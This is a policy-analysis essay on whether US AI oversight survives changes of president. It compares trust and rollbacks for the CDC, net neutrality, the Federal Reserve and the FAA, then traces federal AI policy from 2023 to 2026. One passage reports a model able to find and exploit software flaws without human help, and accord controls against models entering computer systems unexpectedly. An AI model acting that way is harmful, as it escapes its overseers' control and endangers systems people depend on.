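In *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration*, a review of Ragusa and Birkhead's book, Patashnik (2020) advises politicians to plan for a law's durability as they design it, not only for its passage. The same reasoning may apply to executive action. In the formal model in *Persistent unilateral action*, a president's order can strengthen the interest group it benefits, which then reduces the opposition the order would otherwise face.

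How long AI rules last would depend on whether companies reorganize around them. A developer that has hired auditors, built testing into its release process and used the results to win customers has less to gain from repeal than one that files a report twice a year. Voluntary evaluations by CAISI probably lead companies to invest little in such changes. Compulsory audits could lead them to invest more, but only if the requirement stays in force long enough for companies to adapt.

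### Whether changes in trust cause rollbacks

Nearly all of these studies link rollbacks to changes of officeholder, and they can't separate the effect of a new president from the effect of the trust reversal that comes with one. Trust could have an effect of its own in at least four ways.

**Elections.** People who distrust the government might vote out the party that runs it, and its successors might then undo its policies. Marc Hetherington's *The Effect of Political Trust on the Presidential Vote* (1999) found that, in two-way presidential races between 1968 and 1996, distrustful voters were more likely to favor the party out of power. That relationship is harder to interpret now that so many people distrust the government because the other party runs it, since they would have voted against that party anyway.

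*Between Two Fires* has the most direct evidence on whether political risk deters presidents from revoking executive orders. The odds that a president would revoke an order in a given year fell by 83% when the president's disapproval rating rose from 28% to 46%, after controlling for time in office. Revocations were also less common in election years. How much the public cared about the order's subject had no reliable effect.

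These results suggest that public opinion restrains presidents, though they concern opinion of the president rather than trust in the institution at risk. They also count against a simple link between distrust and rollbacks, because presidents with higher disapproval revoked fewer orders. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, since Lowande and Poznansky got unstable results from similar data. Trump's revocations in early 2025 don't fit the pattern, because Gallup already put his disapproval at 48% that January.

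Repeals of laws show the effect of public opinion more clearly. In 1989 Congress repealed an expansion of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, a year after passing it. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* treats the case as an exception to the usual conditions for repeal. Party control of the White House and Congress had not changed, but many older people had become angry about having to pay for the new benefits. Public resistance may also have helped save most of the Affordable Care Act in 2017, when party control favored repeal.

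In both cases, though, people stood to lose money or insurance themselves, as few would if Congress closed CAISI.

**Budgets.** A government can weaken an agency by cutting its funding, without the publicity of a repeal. Soroka and Wlezien found that American spending in several fields follows public demand, and Berry, Burden and Howell found that the party balance in Congress affects the size of programs. Neither result shows that budgets follow trust. CAISI's $10 million budget is so small that Congress could halve or double it with almost no voters hearing about it.

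Cooperation from regulated companies may matter more for AI than for most fields, because CAISI depends on companies volunteering their models. Cullen, Turner and Washington found evidence in tax records that people cheat less when their own party holds the White House, but they studied individual taxpayers. An AI company is more likely to consider whether cooperation will please the president, reassure its customers or prevent stricter rules. If the public stopped trusting CAISI, its approval would be worth less to a company, which might then have less reason to submit a model. That is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

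A better test would add polls about individual agencies to a survival model. Researchers could then compare agencies that had the same legal basis and faced an opposing president, but differed in public trust. If the more trusted agencies lasted longer, trust would have an effect beyond party control. Measuring trust among the new president's supporters separately would also help, since a president would most want to avoid opposition from them.

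## Four comparisons: vaccines, internet rules, the Federal Reserve and aviation safety

In AI policy, a single change of president reversed partisan trust and brought a policy rollback, so it is hard to tell whether one led to the other. Some other fields have had only one of these changes. Federal officials repealed and restored rules for internet providers while most voters in both parties wanted to keep them. Republicans and Democrats have repeatedly changed places in their opinion of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but it has kept its powers. Trust and policy both seem to have changed for vaccine advice, while both seem to have stayed the same for aviation safety.

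### Vaccine advice

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. It can't make anyone follow this advice, but states, doctors and insurers have long relied on it. The CDC is much larger and better known than CAISI, but both depend on others acting on what they publish.

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC for information about the virus, according to KFF, a health policy research organization. In later polls, KFF asked about trust in the CDC's information on vaccines.

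| Date | President | Democrats who trust the CDC | Republicans who trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 (on the coronavirus) | Trump | About 85% | 90% |
| September 2023 | Biden | 88% | About 40% |
| April 2025 | Trump | About 70% | 51% |
| September 2025 | Trump | 64% | About 40% |
| January 2026 | Trump | 55% | 43% |

KFF (2025) found that after Trump returned to office, trust in the CDC was lower among Democrats and higher among Republicans than it had been under Biden. Republican trust soon fell back, and Democrats still trusted the agency more in January 2026, though the gap had narrowed from nearly 50 points to 12.

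Policy changed quickly over the same period. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and appointed replacements. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the administration cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11, according to KFF (2026). Flu and COVID-19 vaccines, for instance, were left for parents to discuss with a doctor.

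Several states responded by issuing their own advice. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to make joint recommendations, and a group of northeastern states made a similar arrangement. They could do this because the CDC's recommendations don't override theirs, whereas a federal AI law might override state rules.

The rollback seems to have reduced trust rather than resulted directly from distrust. About two months before Kennedy dismissed the advisers, around 70% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans trusted the CDC, levels that the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* describes as the peak since Kennedy took office. Trust fell afterward. Kennedy predicted that the new childhood schedule would "rebuild trust in public health", but among adults who had heard about the changes, 53% told KFF that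 they now trusted federal health agencies less, and only 14% said they trusted them more.

An older loss of trust may still have made the rollback possible. Republican trust in the CDC fell by about 50 points between 2020 and 2023, during disputes over masks, school closures and vaccine mandates. If the president's supporters had overwhelmingly trusted the agency, putting Kennedy in charge of it would have been a much bigger political risk. Of the four cases, this one best supports the premise that distrust leads to rollbacks. However, the distrust built up over several years and had much to do with the pandemic. Because Biden took office during it, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the change of president.

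Republicans also approved of the new policies without coming to trust the agency that carried them out. In a 2026 poll reported by PBS News, 80% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats approved of what federal public health agencies had done since Trump returned. Yet in July 2026, similar shares of both parties trusted the CDC for health information, while roughly six in ten Republicans trusted Kennedy or Trump, according to KFF (2026). Many Republicans evidently trusted the people running the government more than its scientists. If the same is true of AI, supporters who approved of a president's cuts to CAISI might still distrust what was left of it.

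The loss of trust also spread to state and local public health agencies, which had no part in the federal changes. Between 2025 and 2026, trust in state agencies fell from 80% to 66%, and trust in local ones from 82% to 70%, the de Beaumont Foundation reports. Both were still much more trusted than the CDC, which stood at 50%. Confidence in older vaccines has held up better. At least eight in ten people in each party told KFF in January 2026 that the polio and measles vaccines were safe for children.

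### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers from favoring some services over others, for example by slowing down a video service that competes with their own or charging it for a faster connection. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted strict rules in February 2015 under Obama, repealed them in December 2017 under Trump and restored them in April 2024 under Biden. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

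All three FCC votes were 3–2 along party lines. The president nominates the FCC's five members, and no more than three can come from one party, so a new president can usually give his party the majority. Biden got his majority only in September 2023, when the Senate confirmed a third Democrat, and the commission restored the rules seven months later.

Voters disagreed far less than the commissioners did. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, surveyed registered voters just before the 2017 repeal, after it, and again in 2022.

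| Survey | President | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed the repeal, December 2017 | Trump | 89% | 75% |
| Opposed the repeal, after it happened | Trump | 90% | 82% |
| Supported restoring the rules, 2022 | Biden | 82% | 65% |

The figures come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality*, its *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* and its later survey of 2,702 voters.

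Support for net neutrality rules was lower in both parties in 2022 than after the repeal, by 17 points among Republicans and eight among Democrats. The implied thermostat predicts lower support under a Democratic president, since people would assume that regulation was already increasing. But the survey questions were different, and some people who oppose repealing a rule may not want the government to bring it back. About two-thirds of Republicans still supported net neutrality under a president they mostly distrusted.

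Their support had little effect on their party's politicians. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52–47 under the Congressional Review Act to cancel the repeal, with only three of its 51 Republicans in favor. The House never voted on the measure.

Part of the reason may be how the researchers measured opinion. They gave people a short briefing on the rules and arguments from both sides before asking for a decision. The results are therefore good evidence of what voters think once they understand the issue, but weak evidence of how many had thought about it beforehand. Politicians have little to fear from voters who support net neutrality in a survey but don't otherwise think about it. Internet providers, meanwhile, knew exactly what the rules would cost them and lobbied hard against them.

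AI rules could similarly have broad support from people who have probably never heard of the offices and requirements involved. If AI becomes a major concern for voters, ignoring their views will be riskier for politicians than it was on net neutrality.

An appeals court struck down the restored rules 18 days before Trump took office, so the last reversal didn't depend on a change of president. The court followed a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and concluded that the FCC had no authority under existing law to impose the rules. Republicans on the FCC would probably have repealed them anyway, but a future Democratic majority could have restored them again. Restoring them now would probably require a new law from Congress. Until then, net neutrality depends on states such as California, which passed its own law in 2018.

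Net neutrality shows that the government can repeal a popular rule, restore it and lose it again while most voters in both parties support it throughout. It is weaker evidence about trust, because the surveys measured support for the rules, not trust in the FCC. Republicans may well have trusted the FCC more under Trump than under Biden, but distrust of the agency can't have turned most of them against its rules.

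### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve sets interest rates and supervises banks. Every April, Gallup asks Americans how much confidence they have in its chair to do or recommend the right thing for the economy. Jerome Powell is an especially useful case because he was chair under Trump, who first nominated him, then Biden, who reappointed him, and then Trump again. Differences in confidence between these presidencies therefore can't come from a change of chair.

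| Period | President | Democrats confident in Powell | Republicans confident in Powell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 (average) | Trump | 48% | 62% |
| 2021–2023 (average) | Biden | 66% | 28% |
| April 2025 | Trump | 37% | 43% |

When Biden replaced Trump, Republicans went from being, on average, 14 points more confident than Democrats in Fed chair Jerome Powell to 38 points less confident. Gallup's *Americans Lack Confidence in Major Economic Leaders* reports these figures and says the same was true of the previous three chairs, Alan Greenspan, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen: the pattern applied to them too. The economists Carola Binder, Cody Couture and Abhiprerna Smit also found this pattern in survey data from 2001 to 2023. Whether people's party held the White House affected their trust in the Fed far more than any demographic difference did, according to WBHM's *A weird partisan pattern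 of trust in the Fed*.

The presidency changed parties three times in those years, and the Fed kept control of interest rates each time. A reversal in partisan trust is not enough by itself to cause a rollback.

The pattern is less clear after Trump's second inauguration. Gallup's *Trump's First-Quarter Approval Rating Below Average, at 45%* reports that Republicans were six points more likely than Democrats to have confidence in Powell in April 2025, a gap that may be within sampling error. Binder, Couture and Smit surveyed more than 3,000 people shortly before and after the inauguration and found that Republicans still trusted the Fed less than Democrats did. Their survey was earlier and asked about the Fed rather than Powell, so both results could be right.

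If Republicans did briefly warm to Powell, it didn't last. In a Gallup poll from December 2025, he had the highest approval rating of any national political figure, 44%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Poll finds every major political figure underwater in approval* (2025). Only 34% of Republicans approved of him, The Daily Beast reported, so his support must have come mostly from Democrats and independents. Trump had spent months insulting him and calling on him to resign, which fits the idea that voters take cues from their party's leaders. But that isn't the whole explanation, because Trump had also attacked Powell from about 2019, and Republicans kept trusting the Fed more than Democrats did. The high inflation that began in 2021 may explain the difference. Binder and colleagues suggest it did lasting damage to the Fed's reputation among Republicans.

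### Attempts to remove the Fed's officials

The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud. The Jerusalem Post reports that no president had tried to remove a governor since the Fed was founded more than a century ago. Cook denies the allegations, and no court has considered whether they are true, according to Newsday.

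In January 2026 the administration also opened a criminal investigation into Powell. Medill on the Hill (2026) reported that members of both parties raised concerns about it at a House hearing that month. The public was divided on the investigation, with 32% of Americans approving and 38% disapproving in a YouGov (2026) poll, but more people trusted Powell than Trump to set interest rates.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Cook, holding that Trump hadn't given her enough notice or a chance to respond, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that accepting any of the government's arguments would have turned the governors' protection into "at-will employment," as quoted in JURIST's *US Supreme Court limits president's authority to fire federal reserve governor*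 (2026). The same day, the court allowed presidents to fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, Fortune (2026) reported.

The ruling lets Trump try again if he follows the proper steps, and he is trying again. In October the White House set up a committee to investigate Cook, which her lawyers called "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). Cook says she won't attend the hearing scheduled for December 14 without major changes, Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports.

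The Fed's independence has survived so far, but narrowly, and mostly because of law and the decisions of a few people. Powell stayed on as a governor after Kevin Warsh replaced him as chair, which left Trump one fewer seat to fill. Williams's *Who really controls the Fed board?* (2026) describes the power struggle this could cause. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026) quotes the journalist Nick Timiraos, who also credits court rulings and the Republican senator Thom Tillis, who blocked Trump's nominees. Timiraos thinks the Democrats' victory in the November Senate elections could be the strongest check yet, because the Senate has to confirm new governors.

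Financial markets may have helped too. They fell when Trump threatened to fire Powell in 2025 and steadied when he said he wouldn't, so he could see an immediate cost. Closing an AI testing center would probably cause no such reaction, because the harm, if any, might not appear for years.

The Fed has been less steady in regulating banks than in setting interest rates. One of its governors leads its supervision of banks. Trump's first-term choice, Randal Quarles, loosened many of the rules. Biden's choice, Michael Barr, proposed much higher capital requirements for large banks, and Trump's next choice, Michelle Bowman, has moved back toward lighter rules. AI oversight is more like regulating banks than setting interest rates, so an AI regulator with the Fed's legal protection might keep its independence and still change its rules every few years.

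### Aviation safety

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and pilots and runs air traffic control. Presidents of both parties have kept its main safety rules, and Congress has usually tightened them after crashes.

In 2009, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress passed a law the next year that led the FAA to require most new airline copilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. The rule took effect in 2013 under Obama and remained in place throughout Trump's first term. Regional airlines wanted Congress to relax it when the FAA's legal authority came up for renewal in 2024, but Congress kept the rule, and the Senate passed the renewal 88–4. Congress also tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, in a law that Trump signed in December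 2020.

The FAA's leadership has been less stable than its rules. Its head serves a five-year term, meant to outlast a presidential term, but Michael Whitaker left after about 15 months, on the day Trump returned to office. In 2025 the Transportation Department also dropped a Biden-era plan to make airlines compensate passengers for long delays. That plan concerned consumer rights, which the parties seem to disagree about more than they do about safety.

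The evidence on trust is much weaker. We have no polls of trust in the FAA by party from before and after a change of president, so we can only infer that the parties stayed close. The inference is reasonable because the FAA resembles the Weather Service and the Park Service, which both parties view favorably. Like them, it provides a service that both Republicans and Democrats use. But opinion may have become more partisan after January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people and Trump blamed the FAA's diversity policies.

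Even if the parties' levels of trust did stay close, that may not be why the rules lasted. Airlines lose customers when people are afraid to fly, and manufacturers need foreign regulators to accept American safety certificates, so both have reasons to want a credible regulator. Crashes also give Congress clear evidence of what went wrong. AI developers have less reason to want a credible regulator, at least until a serious accident makes customers ask for proof that a model is safe.

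### Trust that doesn't come back

The CDC and the Fed suggest that some of the trust a party loses may not come back when its candidate wins.

One way to check whether trust only swings with the presidency is to compare two dates when the same party held the White House. If it does, trust within each party should be roughly the same on both dates.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
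| Trust in the CDC, March 2020 to January 2026 | About 85% → 55% | 90% → 43% |
| Confidence in Powell, 2018–2020 average to April 2025 | 48% → 37% | 62% → 43% |

Trump was president at the start and end of each comparison, yet trust fell in both parties. The CDC comparison is rough, because the survey question changed and people may have been unusually trusting at the start of a pandemic. But Republicans' trust in the CDC fell about 50 points between 2020 and 2023, which is too much to dismiss. It rose only about ten points after Trump returned to office, and that gain soon disappeared.

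*Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) found a similar result in an AP-NORC poll of 1,036 adults, published in September 2026. On most subjects, distrust of federal information depended heavily on party. For example, 60% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans had little or no trust in what the government said about crime. Vaccine recommendations were the only subject without a substantial gap, with about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents expressing little or no trust.

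Democrats and Republicans probably have different reasons for this distrust. Democrats lost much of their trust after Trump and Kennedy took over, so some of it may return under a Democratic president. Republicans distrust the advice even with their own party in charge, so their distrust looks more lasting. Restoring the old advisers and schedule might win back many Democrats while confirming Republicans' suspicions. Each party's trust could then start to rise and fall around a lower average than before.

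A lasting loss of trust would change the cycle predicted for AI. When trust only swings, a regulator always has the support of one party's voters, and a new government can rebuild what the last one dismantled. If each change of control leaves some lasting distrust, each attempt to rebuild starts with less support. Companies and foreign governments might also stop relying on an institution they expect to change again within four years. CAISI has little public trust to lose, so the greater risk may be that it never earns more.

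### Comparing the four cases

The table sorts the cases by whether trust changed sides and whether a rollback followed.

| | Rollback | No rollback |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust reversal** | Vaccine advice | Federal Reserve, on interest rates |
| **No trust reversal** | Net neutrality | Aviation safety |

Only the Fed before 2025 fits its place in the table well. Vaccine advice is in the top row because Republican and Democratic trust moved in opposite directions after Trump's return, but Democrats continued to trust the CDC more than Republicans did. Net neutrality is in the bottom row because opinion of the rules stayed favorable in both parties, but trust in the FCC may have reversed unnoticed. Aviation's place depends on an assumption about trust.

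The Fed case shows that partisan trust can reverse without causing a rollback, and net neutrality shows that a rule can be rolled back even if the public hasn't turned against it. Distrust could still make rollbacks more likely. Vaccine advice gives that claim some support, as long as the distrust has had years to build up in the party that later takes power.

The table also can't show how strongly trust reversals and rollbacks are correlated in general, because the cases were chosen to fill all four boxes. Suppose trust reversed in 50 of 100 regulated fields, and 40 of those 50 had a rollback, compared with 10 of the other 50. The rollback rate would be 80% with a reversal and 20% without one, but taking one field from each box would hide that difference completely. The choice of fields also affects how stable regulation looks. Power-plant carbon rules and the Consumer Financial Protection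 Bureau, for instance, would have made it look much less stable than aviation and the Fed do.

Trump was president during the net neutrality repeal, the vaccine changes and the attempts to remove Fed officials, so some of what looks like the effect of changing parties may be the effect of one unusually combative president. Net neutrality is the best evidence against this, because the FCC split along party lines under Obama and Biden too.

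Of the four cases, net neutrality looks most like AI oversight today. Each has support in both parties and regulators who answer to whoever won the last election. The main difference is that Democratic and Republican politicians had taken opposite sides on net neutrality by 2015 and haven't yet done so on AI.

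## Federal AI oversight from 2023 to 2026

Federal AI oversight has changed direction twice since 2023. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In the spring of 2026, with the same party in power, his administration started to build its own oversight.

This record mostly supports the premise that AI oversight rests on legal instruments that are easy to undo, but it gives much less support to the premise that swings in trust or demand lead to rollbacks.

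### Biden's reporting duty

Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Most of it applied to the government itself, but one part required developers to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for the sake of national defense. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

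In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun demanding this information. That September the department proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter. According to ARI, some Republicans in Congress objected that the Defense Production Act wasn't meant for collecting such information. A separate proposal would have required cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

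Neither rule was final when Biden left office. After almost 15 months, the only federal reporting duty for frontier developers still depended on an executive order and a disputed reading of an old law.

### What the revocation ended

Trump's revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, and his freeze on regulations stopped both proposed rules. Three days later he signed another order requiring officials to review everything agencies had done because of Biden's order, and to suspend or revoke whatever didn't "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

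Some of the Biden administration's safeguards survived the review. Biden's budget office had written guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI, with extra safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise it. The April 2025 version replaced those two categories with one, "high-impact" AI, but still required agencies to test such systems before using them and to assess their likely effects.

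In the week of the revocation, ARI judged the immediate impact to be limited. That was fair for most of the order, which instructed agencies to do work they had already largely done. But the loss of the reporting duty was significant, and no compulsory federal duty had replaced it by December 2026.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute outlasted Biden's order. ARI and a technology trade association had led a coalition of more than 45 groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, in asking Congress to establish the institute in law. ARI expected the new administration to keep the institute or something like it, but at least to change its name.

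In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. He also gave it a narrower job, centered on the abilities of foreign models and on national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a leading role in evaluating frontier models for those dangers. The government had therefore committed to some testing well before it turned toward oversight in 2026.

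The center's leadership was much less stable than its work. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In the spring of 2026 the administration dismissed another director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, days after he started. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns at the end of April, but by November the center again had no permanent leader.

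Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, under Biden, and again up to $10 million for CAISI in January 2026, under Trump. Goldman reports that even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, called the center underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts. This suggests that support for a government testing center extends beyond the party that founded it.

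The testing agreements also survived. The institute signed its first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and a year later both companies said they were still working with the renamed center. CAISI added three more companies in May 2026. Judged by function rather than name, pre-release testing survived the change of president better than any other part of Biden's program. The center has stopped publishing research, so it is hard to tell whether this is still true.

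### The turn toward oversight

By early May 2026, officials were alarmed by Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws in software without human help. The Trump administration, which had spent more than a year attacking AI regulation, was considering an executive order on how to evaluate models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that companies should release future models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that this was "a 180 for the Trump administration".

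Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, by Ferren and Nguyen, reports that critics inside the administration feared such a long wait would help Chinese competitors. On June 2, Trump privately signed a version that allowed 30 days for review.

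Ferren sees the delay as a sign that Trump's officials still disagree. Some want to free American companies from regulation so they can outpace China, some want the government to control AI and use it for military advantage, and others want to deal with the worst risks now. All three groups are in the same administration, so a change in their relative influence could alter AI policy without an election.

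### The June order and the unpublished framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

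Trump's AI order differs from Biden's in almost every important detail, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes it as "a full circle, completed in 17 months".

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | None, since taking part is voluntary |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
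| What the government receives | Information, including test results | Access to the model itself |
| Main bodies in charge | Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA |

The Biden administration could compel developers to report but didn't require them to hand over a model. Under Trump, officials can examine a model only if its developer agrees. The new program is also narrower because its threshold depends only on hacking ability. It would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

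Under one clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes a compulsory license or approval for new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the May draft had the same restriction, despite officials' earlier talk of an "FDA for AI". The clause prevents officials from using this order to impose licensing, but it doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law, and a later president could remove it.

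The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. This affects how we judge durability, because the government could keep testing models while CAISI, which used to do the testing, became less important. Moving the work to the NSA might protect it, since intelligence agencies have larger budgets and supporters in both parties, but the public would learn less about the results.

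On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders can't check what companies agreed to or notice if a later government quietly weakens it.

Ferren expects American frontier developers to cooperate anyway, if only to avoid stricter rules later. On that view, participation in a voluntary program depends partly on the threat of a compulsory one and could fall if that threat went away.

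### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump hosted the leaders of the largest AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The six signatories promised several layers of technical controls, teams to monitor their models, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord was called "morally binding" and left room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

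The accord originally had no deadlines. A White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of implementing it and adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on dates. In addition to the safety teams, auditors and minimum standards, the companies are to announce a plan for their technical controls by December 31. Stan reports that they also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027.

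The controls cover more than hacking. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should also monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These aims are closer to the original AI Safety Institute's concerns than to the June order.

The accord shares some provisions with the bills in Congress, including outside audits. The main difference is that the accord provides no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor's findings. Each company also chooses its own auditor. None of the deadlines has passed, so we don't yet know whether the companies will meet them.

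### The midterms and the bills planned for 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). By November 8 they had secured at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and won 254 House seats to the Republicans' 162, with two Senate races and 19 House races undecided (Washington Policy Review, 2026, *So, About That Election*).

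Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided some local races and ballot measures but not the national result. He still expects that result to change AI policy a great deal. He predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing and government approval for the most powerful models.

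Unless both houses pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Maria Cantwell, whose AI framework would also make some duties compulsory, is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee.

Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. If Democrats won every undecided race, they would have 273 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills would then need four Republican votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so Democrats would need 17 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Strong AI legislation therefore depends mostly on whether Trump would sign it.

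Hashim thinks Trump might accept compulsory approval. AI companies may oppose regulation less as they prepare for a possible Democratic president after 2028, and the election defeat may lead Trump to replace some of his advisers. I think this is possible but optimistic, because in May Trump rejected even a voluntary review on the grounds that it could last 90 days.

Democrats don't need the president's signature to hold hearings, block nominees or bargain over spending, including CAISI's budget. A committee could also demand to see the unpublished testing framework. Divided government should make existing oversight a little more secure, because Lewis found that agencies are less likely to close when different parties hold the presidency and Congress.

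### Which parts were easiest to undo

The legal strength of each federal AI oversight measure does little to explain which ones Trump removed. He ended the reporting duty with one signature and could have closed the AI Safety Institute nearly as easily, but did not.

| Part of Biden's oversight | Legal footing | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for developers | Executive order | Ended with the revocation |
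| Reporting rules for developers and cloud companies | Proposed rules | Frozen within days |
| AI Safety Institute | Department's existing powers | Stayed open with a new name and a narrower job |
| Testing agreements | Voluntary | Continued and expanded |
| Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI | Budget office guidance | Rewritten, but partly kept |

The testing agreements had the weakest legal basis but lasted well, while the compulsory reports ended first. This is likely because companies and many Republicans objected to the reporting duty, whereas the testing agreements were voluntary and several large companies had lobbied for the institute.

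The record also suggests that survival is an imperfect measure of an oversight program's success. Voluntary oversight may last because it requires so little. Companies would have more reason to want a program repealed if it could stop a dangerous release.

Weak instruments, such as executive orders, are also quick to create. The June order came within weeks of the alarm over Mythos, whereas a new agency rule would probably have taken more than a year. If the United States had relied on statutes alone, Trump would have found it harder to remove Biden's reporting requirement, but his officials might also have had no way to respond to Mythos until Congress acted.

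### Party control or new capabilities

Party control explains the 2025 revocation well. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order in their July 2024 platform, and Trump did so six months later. The decision did not depend on new evidence about AI, and he made it before his officials had reviewed what the order had achieved.

A change of party doesn't explain the 2026 turn well, because the same party was in power. The most likely cause is the one officials gave, that a model with alarming abilities had appeared and they feared what criminals and foreign governments could do with a similar one. The timing fits this explanation, as does the content of the order, which mostly deals with cybersecurity.

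We should be a little careful about attributing this policy change to a new model, because an impressive one has nearly always come out shortly before any policy change. But in this case officials named the model themselves, which is much stronger evidence of a link than the timing alone. Biden's 2023 order also followed a jump in AI's abilities rather than a change of party, though officials then had a wider range of worries.

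New capabilities may explain when the administration acted, but party doctrine still seems to have influenced how far it went. A Democratic administration might well have responded to Mythos by reviving the compulsory reports. Trump's officials wanted many of the same things from developers but avoided anything that resembled a license.

This pattern is tentative because it rests on only two expansions and one rollback. If it holds, the cycle predicted for AI omits an important factor, which is fear of the technology. Oversight could grow under either party when AI becomes frightening enough, and a change of president would matter most in the calmer periods between scares.

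### Reversals without a change of party in Europe

The European Union has also weakened its AI rules, without a new party taking power first. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment took effect that postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

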